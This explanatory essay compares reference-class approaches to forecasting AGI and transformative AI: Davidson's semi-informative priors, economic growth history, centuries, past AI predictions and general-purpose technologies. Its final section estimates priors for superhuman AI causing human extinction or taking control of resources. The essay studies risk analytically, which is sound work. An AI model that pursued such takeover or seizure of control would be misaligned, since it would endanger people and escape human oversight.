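The weakness of this class is that it contains only successes, and fields that failed are less well known. If the 11 advances were everything that scientific fields had ever attempted, half of all goals would have been met within 75 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. If, hypothetically, 22 other goals of the same kind remained unmet, only a sixth of all goals would have been met within 75 years, and the first-trial probability would drop to about 1/376. Davidson tried to allow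 for this in the conservative estimate of 1/300, but he relied on judgement because nobody had a list of the failures.

The second class checks whether the method gives sensible results elsewhere. In the comments on Davidson's forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), a reader suggested applying it to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson agreed that it could be. If scientists are trying to build ten such technologies and each gets a high first-trial probability, the method predicts several transformative inventions every few decades, more than history would suggest. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 of the ten to arrive in any ten-year period, or less than 1/200 a year for each technology. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/200 a year after 100 years of failure.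 He thought this check was highly relevant in principle, but put very little trust in the exact numbers because it is unclear which projects belong among the ten.

The third class puts a number on a common objection to AGI, that its effects would be too large to be realistic. Davidson assumed that two past developments had been transformative enough to count. Spread evenly over the 10,000 years or so since people began farming, that is one every 5,000 years. But technology advances much faster now, and if the chance of a transformative development in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the chance is far higher in a modern year than in an ancient one. This raises the bound to 1/130. Two cases are very few, and perhaps neither was as large a change as AGI would be.

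The mathematical conjectures have the best data, which AI Impacts collected without selecting for difficulty, but they are the least like AGI. A conjecture is one precisely stated problem, whereas building AGI may involve solving many problems that nobody has stated yet.

Davidson combined the four classes by judgment, not by formula. He thought the first-trial probability was probably between 1/1000 and 1/100, and chose 1/300 as the central value, "perhaps higher". The two upper bounds are as consistent with 1/300,000 as with 1/300. The forecast is not negligible mainly because of the first class, which consists of successes, so a reader who distrusts that list has good reason to distrust the 4.2%. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, which would presumably have lowered the number.

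### Years, researchers or computation

A year of AI research in 1960 involved a handful of people and very little computation, while a year in 2020 involved tens of thousands of people and computers that provided billions of times more computation per dollar. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation using two other definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and the other was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation ever used to train an AI system. He used percentages because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how much effort AGI requires. On this view, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

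| Chance of AGI by 2036, by trial | Low (1/1000) | Central (1/300) | High (1/100) | High, starting around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The researcher-year version raises the forecast because AI research has grown faster than research in general. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson took as typical of the fields in his reference classes, while the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field, so he could in effect count the 64 years as about 159 and the next 16 as about 40. The formula then gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The forecast only doubles because the extra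 trials include past failures as well as future chances.

Davidson needed a way to convert increases in computation into equivalent amounts of research. He used the image-classification study that Cotra also used, in which the computation needed for the same performance had halved about five and a half times in seven years, while total research effort had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. At that rate, each tenfold increase in training computation is equivalent to about 11 years of work in a typical field.

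Davidson assumes that the largest training run in 1956 cost $1. By 2020 the largest was GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million. Because computing had become about 10¹¹ times cheaper, the computation used in the largest run had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about 193 years. Davidson made two forecasts for 2036. If the largest run costs $100 million, computation grows by another 3.3 orders of magnitude and the chance of AGI is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, computation grows by 6.3 orders of magnitude and the chance is 12%. The average is a little under 10%.

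The 15% in the table is higher because Davidson averaged this calculation with three others that use biological quantities like Cotra's. One of these spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ for evolution. Each order of magnitude gets 4%, and the remaining 20% is for higher requirements. This version gives 15% with the lower spending and 29% with the higher, since it starts just before GPT-3 and so includes few failures. It also departs from the rule descended from Laplace's, under which each failure makes the next trial less likely to succeed. Here each failure raises the probability of the remaining orders of magnitude, as it did for the forecaster who spread 80% over twelve of them.

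### What non-arrival does to the weights

To get a single forecast, Davidson gave each version a weight and then adjusted the weights for the fact that AGI had not arrived. To see why the adjustment matters, suppose a button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and you think the two are equally likely. The first press has a 25% chance of making a sound. If you kept your weights fixed after each silent press, you would give every press a 25% chance, and the chance of a sound in three presses would be 58%. That is too high, because you think there is a 50% chance that the button can never make a sound. The first silent press should raise the weight on "never" from 50% to 67%. With the weights updated after each silent press, the chance of a sound in three presses is 44%.

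The same applies to models of AGI. The version with yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave an 82% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2020, so AGI's absence is very weak evidence against it. Laplace's rule gave that outcome a 1 in 65 chance, so AGI's absence is strong evidence against the rule. A model on which AGI is impossible gave that outcome a 100% chance.

| | Low | Central | High |
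|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly trials) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
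| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition. The low column combines several cautious choices and the high column several bold ones, so both are fairly extreme. The argument from the brain makes it hard to believe that AGI is literally impossible, but Davidson also meant the weight on impossibility to cover the view that AGI needs so many separate advances that a century of work has a negligible chance of producing it.

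The weight on "impossible" can grow a lot as years pass without AGI. If a forecaster starts with 20% on "impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule, Davidson's figures put the weight on "impossible" at 92% by 2020 and the chance of AGI by 2036 at only 1.6%. (The formula gives 94%, which makes little difference.) If the forecaster replaces Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the 20% rises only to 29%, and the forecast is 6.3%. The lower first-trial probability makes the 2036 forecast about four times higher because the absence of AGI through 2020 is weaker evidence against that model.

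"Impossible" reached 92% because the first 64 years without AGI showed that Laplace's rule was a bad model, and the forecaster had listed no other alternative. The 92% therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that AGI is impossible. Suppose the initial weights are 20% on "impossible", 40% on Laplace's rule and 40% on a model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. By 2020, the weights are 37% on "impossible", about 1% on Laplace's rule and 62% on the 1/300 model. Since adding one model changes the conclusion so much, a forecaster should include models between the extremes before updating on any evidence.

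### The same forecast at the end of 2026

If AGI as Davidson defines it has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, and 10 years will remain until the end of 2036. The calendar version with *f* at 1/300 then gives 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, down from 4.2%.

The denominator is 379 in both calculations because each year that passes without AGI adds one failure and leaves one fewer year to forecast. The forecast for 2036 is therefore the number of years left divided by 379, and it will fall in a straight line to 0.26% at the start of 2036 if AGI still hasn't arrived. Nearly all of this fall comes from having less time left, rather than from learning that AGI is harder than expected. The chance for the next single year has slipped only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of AGI within the next 16 years, as opposed to by 2036, is still 4.2%.

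But in those years AI went from GPT-3 to systems that speed up research at a leading company 1.7-fold. The calendar version's estimate would have fallen by the same amount if AI had not improved at all. That version counts only whether AGI has arrived, so a year of rapid progress and a year of stagnation both count as one failure.

Counting researchers or computation changes how many trials each year contains. If AI research has kept growing at 11% a year, the researcher-year version now gives about 5% by 2036. The growth figures Alexander compared with Cotra's assumptions imply that the computation used in training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2020, leaving aside better algorithms. Over six years, that is growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude, as much as in Davidson's lower forecast for the whole period to 2036. If this growth continues for another ten years, Davidson's central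 exchange rate gives about a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, or about 5% if growth slows to 1.9-fold a year. Spreading the probability evenly up to evolution's 10⁴¹ operations gives about 29% and 15% for the same two growth rates.

All of these versions except the evenly spread one still count the extra computation used since 2020 as failed trials. Faster growth raises the probability only because it implies more future trials. A forecaster who expected growth to stop tomorrow would therefore get a lower probability from the computation version than someone who had seen no growth since 2020. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the full weighted model's central forecast for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%.

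### Is every year a fresh throw of the dice?

The model treats AI research as a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Epoch AI's guide, *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, called this nowhere near "a remotely sane model". The commenter pointed out that the earliest attempts at any invention had almost no chance, and that success became nearly inevitable once inventors had the right materials and understanding. Thousands of ancient Greeks working for centuries would not have made an electric light bulb, but by the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy was producing short-lived electric light, and someone patented an incandescent bulb about 40 years before Edison's.

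Another commenter replied that Edison's search was trial and error. He tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, each with about the same chance of working, and by luck could have found carbonised cotton much sooner. The critic answered that this search was the short final stage of a much longer effort, most of which had no chance of producing a good bulb.

The critic is right about light bulbs, and Davidson agrees that AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957. To test how much this affects the forecast, he built a version in which AGI needs several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements makes AGI less likely in the early years and, because the total for the century is fixed,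 more likely in the later ones. When the achievements have to come one after another, the chance for a given year is again within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years of research.

This reply works for the person in isolation, who knows that at least one achievement is missing but not how many. For that person, a roughly constant chance is a reasonable average over all the dates at which the necessary materials and understanding might become available. The reply doesn't work for someone who can see them becoming available. An observer in 1875 who knew about the existing bulbs, the better vacuum pumps and the dozens of competing inventors would have been foolish to forecast electric light from the number of years people had gone without it.

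### Was there ever a first trial?

The same critic on LessWrong doubted that AGI research had a clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. This objection is less serious, because nobody estimates the first-trial probability by looking at first trials. A value of 1/300 a year is equivalent to a 25% chance of success in a century. If we counted trials in months instead, the same judgement would give a first-trial probability of about 1/3,600, and the forecast for 2036 would still be 4.2%. The difficulty is in justifying the 25%, which depends on the list of 11 successes and how far one discounts it.

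The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a better objection in the comments on Davidson's forum post. We think of AGI as "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it in 65 years. If we lower the first-trial probability because AGI seems ambitious, then lower the estimate again for the 65 failed years, we count the same failure twice. Sempere also noted that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were very optimistic. They proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

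Davidson replied that a machine that could automate nearly all human labour would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, and that the organisers' optimism was a reason for a higher first-trial probability, though not one as high as 50%. He granted that his knowledge of the failure might have influenced his range of 1/1000 to 1/100, in which case the range would be too low. Anyone choosing a 1956 probability today knows what happened next, so some double counting is hard to avoid. The effect can be large. Someone who thinks a forecaster in 1956 would have said 1/100 should now give AGI by 2036 a chance of 10/179, or 5.6%, about twice the central figure.

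### No credit for partial progress

Davidson built in the most serious limitation on purpose. The person in isolation doesn't know what AI can do, so no achievement short of AGI can raise the forecast. Even the version with several required achievements has this problem if we treat them as independent. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 achievements and researchers have managed 997. If each of the last three still has the 20% chance by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives after 64 years of failure, the chance of all three by then is 0.8%. The 997 successes don't make the last three look easier, though in real research they usually would.

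Davidson presented the result as a prior that forecasters should revise using evidence about AI itself. He compared relying on the prior alone to forecasting the next iPhone's release from past releases when Apple has already announced the date. In 2021 he thought AI systems were still far from AGI, so this evidence should lower the forecast for the next few years. Evidence since then supports raising it instead, so the prior alone now gives a near-term forecast that is too low.

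Other forecasts differ greatly from the base rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computation have central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Some of the gap is due to the review's definition of AGI, which is less demanding than Davidson's: AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better.

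A prior of 2.6% that AGI arrives by 2036 is odds of about 1 to 37. To raise that to even odds, the evidence about AI must be 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it would be otherwise. To reach 20%, it must be about 9 times as likely. AI that writes most of the code at leading companies and speeds up their research is much more likely if AGI is ten years away than if it is centuries away. But the comparison has to include every case in which AGI arrives after 2036, and such AI would be less surprising if AGI were only 20 years away. A factor of 9 therefore seems easy to defend, but a factor of 37 needs some argument for why the remaining problems will not take another decade or two.

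A forecaster who starts from the computation version's estimate of 10% needs evidence with a Bayes factor of only about 9 to reach 50%. But the 10% already accounts for the growth in training runs, so only what AI has done with the extra computation can count as new evidence.

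## Which other classes has transformative AI been placed in, and what does each imply?

Davidson's base rate comes from comparing AGI with other things that researchers have tried to invent. Writers have also compared transformative AI with past jumps in economic growth, past centuries, earlier predictions about AI, and technologies such as electricity. Some comparisons make transformative AI look almost inevitable this century, and others make it look absurd.

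### Periods of economic growth

The industrial revolution made the economy grow faster, so past jumps in growth are possible precedents for transformative AI. Cotra's biological anchors report counted AI as transformative if it made world output grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30.

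Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no sign of speeding up. Over the last 10,000 years, however, the growth of world output has sped up, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extrapolating from the last 150 years suggests that growth of about 2% will continue, while extrapolating from the whole period suggests another tenfold rise in the growth rate within decades.

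Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, put a date on the longer trend. He took estimates of world output that rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, and fitted a model in which a larger economy grows faster. Without its random shocks, the model has the form

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is world output, and *s* and *B* are constants estimated from the data. If *B* is one half, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, as they did on the shrinking curve in the *AI 2027* forecasts. In Roodman's model, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. That can't happen, and Roodman treats the date only as a reason to think an upswing this century more plausible.

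The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) described two million years of estimated output with three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) instead of a smooth curve. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that a new mode could begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

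By Roodman's figures, world output has multiplied about a hundredfold since 1820. If the industrial mode ends after a 200-fold to 500-fold increase, growth of 3% a year would bring the end roughly between 2040 and 2075. But history contains only two earlier changes of mode, so this is weak evidence.

| Record | Pattern | Result of extending it |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person since 1870 | Steady growth of about 2% a year | About 2% a year in 2100 |
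| World output since 10,000 BCE | Growth rises with the size of the economy | Explosive growth, around 2047 (Roodman) |
| World output over two million years | Three modes, each about 100 times faster than the last | A new mode within a century (Hanson) |

The recent part of the record matters as well as the early part. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how many years world output took to double each time since the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The doublings were still getting faster in 1975 but have slowed down since then.

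Two people with the same record can get different answers if they count in different units. The growth rate of world output has risen tenfold twice in the 12,000 years that Roodman studied. If we spread those rises evenly over the years, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1%. But world output doubled only about fifteen times in that period, and at 3% growth a year it will double about three more times by 2100. If we spread the two rises evenly over doublings instead, the chance of another is about a third.

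Extending the long trend has produced wrong predictions before. The first tenfold rise in growth took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so someone in 1900 who expected the third to be quicker by the same factor would have predicted growth of 30% a year by about 1940. Roodman recounts that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

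Roodman's model also predicts past output poorly. When he fitted it only to the data before 1820, 1870 or 1913 and simulated what came next, actual output on that date was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. Output since 1990 has been lower than the model would suggest. The long curve looks smooth partly because he fitted it after the fact. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had published a model of this kind, conceded the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to informal argument.

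A theory of why growth sped up would be more useful than a curve fitted to past growth. In one theory, growth came from a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better ideas about farming made it possible to feed more people. The loop broke after about 1880, when people in richer countries had fewer children as they became wealthier, and growth soon levelled off. In this theory, AI that could do research as well as people would restore the loop, because the income from its ideas would pay for more AI. Other economists explain the industrial revolution by a single change, such as a shift to production that needed less land, which gives less reason to expect AI to speed up growth.

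Economists who forecast growth mostly expect the steady trend to continue. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson found, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, and had not asked about explosive growth or mentioned advanced AI. The experts extended this short record. Davidson would rely on it more for the next few years, because its data are better, and increasingly on the longer record for forecasts further ahead.

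Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives at least a 10% chance that AI will drive growth of 30% a year this century, and at least a 25% chance that growth will slow until the economy takes about 50 years to double. The 10% is the product of a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time and a more than one-third chance that growth then reaches that rate.

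The history of growth is evidence only about the second of these two chances, not about whether anyone will build human-level AI, so treating 2047 as a forecast of transformative AI misuses it. It is most useful as a reply to people who dismiss transformative AI because the economy has never grown at 30% a year, since someone in 1400 could have dismissed growth of 3% a year for the same reason.

### Centuries

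A sceptic can also set the economy aside and use centuries as the reference class. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, argued that we should start with a very low probability that ours is the most influential time in history, because there are a great many centuries and only one can be the most influential. Someone who claims that AI makes our century the most influential therefore needs very strong evidence.

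In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky uses this argument to explain why people often find such claims "too wild" to believe. He suggests that people react this way when a simple comparison makes a claim look very unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google can be compared with the millions of start-ups that did not become Google. The comparison creates a burden of proof, the amount of evidence needed to get from the prior to the claim.

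Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on which ancestors we count as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is less than 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky's estimate is far higher than these figures. He gives about a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it arrives, he gives at least an even chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least an even chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Together these imply a 15% to 30% chance that ours is the most important century, depending on how strictly we define "most important". Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 15%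 would take evidence about 18,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.

In the discussion of an early version of MacAskill's argument, the philosopher Toby Ord replied that centuries should not all get the same prior. A century can be pivotal because something irreversible happens in it, such as human extinction. If that happens early, it cannot happen again later, so earlier centuries should get more of the probability. Ord suggested a rule like Laplace's.

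If we apply Laplace's rule to the 3,000 or so centuries since modern humans appeared, the chance of something decisive happening in the next century is about 1 in 3,000. It is about 1 in 100 if we count only the 100 centuries since people began farming. Neither estimate depends on how long the future will be, so someone who hopes humanity will last for billions of years can still think something decisive could happen soon.

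Karnofsky gets a similar figure in another way. In the last 10,000 years, people have gone from the first civilisations to building computers and exploring the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to give them a 10% chance of starting a stable galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years. Spread over 100 centuries, that is 1 in 1,000 per century. Raising this to 15% would take evidence about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That is still strong evidence, but the ratio is a hundredth of the one needed earlier.

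Karnofsky also argues that growth cannot continue at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. If the most important century will be one of fast growth, and fast growth began about two centuries ago, there are only about 82 candidates, and the prior for ours rises above 1%. As with the growth record, the narrower class gives the higher probability, and we can defend using it only if we have a reason to expect decisive events when growth is fast.

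All of these are priors on whether this century is the most important in history, which is a different question from whether it will bring transformative AI. The industrial revolution transformed the world without obviously making the nineteenth century the most important. Someone who puts the chance that ours is the most important at 1 in 100,000 can still think AI will probably change the world as much as steam power did. MacAskill's argument counts mainly against the later steps in Karnofsky's argument, in which AI permanently settles who controls the future.

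Karnofsky thinks the argument is too general, because somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably convince those people that they don't. His objection is a good reason not to treat the prior as decisive, but not a reason to ignore it. A lottery winner also starts with a tiny chance of having won, and rightly stops doubting after checking the ticket. Forecasts of AI are much weaker evidence than a winning ticket, so a low prior should have more influence on what we conclude from them.

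### Past predictions of AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Those dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had also clustered around 16 to 25 years ahead.

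Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet and so wrongly concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Moravec and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same title.

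Researchers working specifically on AGI put AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. People who choose to work on AGI presumably tend to think it is near, so the 54% does not show that they know more.

People who make public predictions also differ from those who don't, since someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in two hundred. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same data, public predictions were roughly a decade earlier than similar people's survey answers.

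Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and concluded that optimism was highest between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have often exaggerated it. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained other obvious errors.

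In the first survey of computer scientists, in 1972, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found little sign of a second wave of failed predictions in the 1980s, when the excitement was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The database has only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. We therefore have one period of over-optimism, among a small group of scientists who knew one another, rather than a long series of independent failures.

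As a reference class, the fifteen failures don't show that today's predictions will fail too, because until human-level AI exists, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed. Suppose that AI arrives in 2040, and that 100 excellent forecasters had spread their dates evenly around that year. On the last day of 2039, about 50 of the dates would have passed, and all 50 predictions would have been wrong. Bad forecasters would also have a 100% failure rate on that day.

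The failed predictions are still some evidence that AI was harder than Simon and others thought. Davidson's count of failed years already includes this, so lowering the result again because of the failed predictions counts the same evidence twice. The failures are also evidence about how people predict. Some early researchers thought that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intellect, but computers came to beat everyone at chess without doing so. This lowers our trust in later forecasters only to the extent that they reason in the same way.

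Armstrong and Sotala gave a reason to expect anyone's predictions of when human-level AI will arrive to be poor. People become good at judgments by repeating similar tasks and quickly learning whether they were right, and people predicting this date can do neither. This is a reason to spread a forecast over a wider range of dates, including earlier ones, rather than simply adding years to it.

The tendency to put AI about 20 years away is also less foolish than it sounds. If AI had a constant 1 in 30 chance of arriving each year, the median forecast would stay about 20 years away until it came. A forecaster using Laplace's rule would lower that chance after each year without AI, so their median forecast would get further away. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. The forecasters may not have learned much from the years without AI, or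 they may have seen enough progress to make up for them.

### General-purpose technologies

According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), economists usually treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that can spread through the whole economy. Electricity is the standard example. A forecaster who uses this class counts the years between the invention and its full effect. Davidson dates the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States to 1880–1950, about 70 years. The mobile phone went on sale in 1983 at about $10,000, and 38 years later around 3.5 billion people used smartphones.

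The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) made the best-known case for this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*. They point out that electricity did little for factories at first, when owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, at the pace that companies, laws and workers adapt.

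This class is evidence about how fast a technology spreads once it exists, not about when it will exist. Electrification's 70 years, for example, are counted from when generators were already on sale. The class therefore has little bearing on the date of AGI, but it matters a great deal for the date of transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. If AGI then takes 30 years to change the economy, the chance of transformative AI by that route is close to zero by 2040 and reaches 60% only by 2065. If it takes five years, the chance is 60% by 2040.

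So far, the evidence of 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor for most of the economy but not for AI research. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, a change that took a few years rather than decades, and it has sped up progress at one of them about 1.7-fold. Elsewhere its effects are much smaller, and world output is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. AI companies were the easiest place to start because their work is digital, they can quickly test whether code runs, and their staff built the tools, while a hospital has none of these advantages. The exception is important because faster AI research could lead sooner to systems that other industries find easier to adopt.

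One objection to this reference class is that AGI could help a factory owner redesign the factory, which electricity could not do. A company might also take on an AI worker much as it hires a remote employee, without rebuilding anything. Davidson calculates that electrification would have taken seven years if technological change had been ten times faster, but this isn't evidence that AI would spread that quickly, because it assumes the faster change that people disagree about.

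The reply is that some parts of the economy would still hold back the rest. Fisher and Severini describe research in which slow innovation in one sector delays every sector that depends on it, and an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. A drug that an AI designed in a day would still have to go through trials. This is a good argument against a sudden jump in the whole economy, but a weaker one against large effects within a decade or two, because many kinds of work have no equivalent of a drug trial.

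Forecasters who expect a technology to level off can also be wrong about the level it will reach. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a critic of explosive forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population. In the United States it is now about 92%. Modis had offered the figure as illustrative, but the gap shows how hard it is to predict where such a curve will level off from its early part.

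### What follows if superhuman AI arrives

Some forecasters take the arrival of superhuman AI as given and use reference classes to estimate its consequences. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of possible comparisons and used them to estimate the chance that such AI would cause human extinction. The prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The table gives the figures for the first 50 years after superhuman AI appears.

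| Class | What Freitas-Groff counts | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | Species that die out when a more capable one appears | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Alleged extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, engineered pandemics, supernovae and the like | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions caused by inventions that might have seemed able to cause one | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
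| Current AI systems | Deaths in recorded AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Product defects | Serious faults in cars, drugs and food | Almost 0–59% | 2.3% |

The first class, and the one people most often use in argument, is the arrival of a more capable species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that ours could come to depend on machines in the same way. About half of all species of very large animals died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, as humans spread around the world. If superhuman AI is to us as humans were to mammoths, the natural starting estimate of our chance of extinction is 50%.

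But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaged over all eight, the figure is about 6%, and averaged over some 450 species of primate it is about 0.1%. Joe Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. To choose between 50% and 0.1%, we have to decide whether superhuman AI would be more like humans or more like a slightly cleverer ape, and most of the disagreement is about that.

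The class of alleged threats gives a figure more than a thousand times lower than the species class does. Freitas-Groff thinks this figure is probably too low, because an AI with a goal, unlike an asteroid, might look for survivors. On the other hand, scientists have good evidence that a large asteroid could kill everyone, while the case that superhuman AI could do so still rests mostly on argument.

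Freitas-Groff trusts the reference classes of AI incidents and product defects much less. Too few people have died in AI incidents to support extrapolating to billions of deaths, and none of the statistical distributions Freitas-Groff tried fit the data. The result for product defects depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe, since the class includes both recalled cars and the cancer risk that American regulators accept.

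The averaging method matters as much as the classes. Freitas-Groff's overall figure for 50 years is 3.75% as an ordinary weighted average and 0.03% as a geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude. Estimates of 10% and 0.001% have an ordinary average of about 5% and a geometric mean of 0.1%. The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the highest estimates, while a single tiny estimate can pull the geometric mean far below a large one. If we are unsure which class is right, the ordinary average is the better choice, because a 50% chance that the true risk is 10% makes the risk at least 5%.

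Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of the resources now available to people AI would control, with a prior of between 5% and 60%. The estimate drew partly on a class of organisations, on the view that governments and companies are already more intelligent than any one person. Their shares of assets, spending and employment average 20%. But people own the companies and elect many of the governments, so it is unclear how much control the organisations have taken from people.

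For extinction caused by an invention, Freitas-Groff had to estimate the frequency of something that has never happened. The rule for this is

P(event in the next case) = (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of cases so far and *k* the number in which the event occurred. If the event has never occurred, this is 0.5/(*n* + 1). The rule resembles Laplace's, but adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure instead of one of each. Statisticians call the starting assumption behind it the Jeffreys prior. Ten kinds of threatening invention without an extinction give 0.5/11, or 4.5%. If we count about 90 inventions separately, the figure falls to 0.5%, although history is the same.

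The result depends mostly on the starting assumption. The rule gives a 50% chance of extinction before the first case and 4.5% after ten safe inventions. Laplace's rule also starts at 50% but falls only to 8.3%. Starting at 1 in 1,000 and adjusting with Davidson's formula, with one virtual success, gives 1 in 1,010 after the same ten inventions.

Ten cases cannot show which of these people is right. If each invention had a 1% chance of causing extinction, we would still see ten safe ones 90% of the time, and if the chance were 0.01%, we would see them 99.9% of the time. The ten cases are evidence only against very high risks. If the chance were 37%, we would see ten safe inventions about 1% of the time. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the 4.5% as something like an upper bound, since the rule starts at 50% and ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

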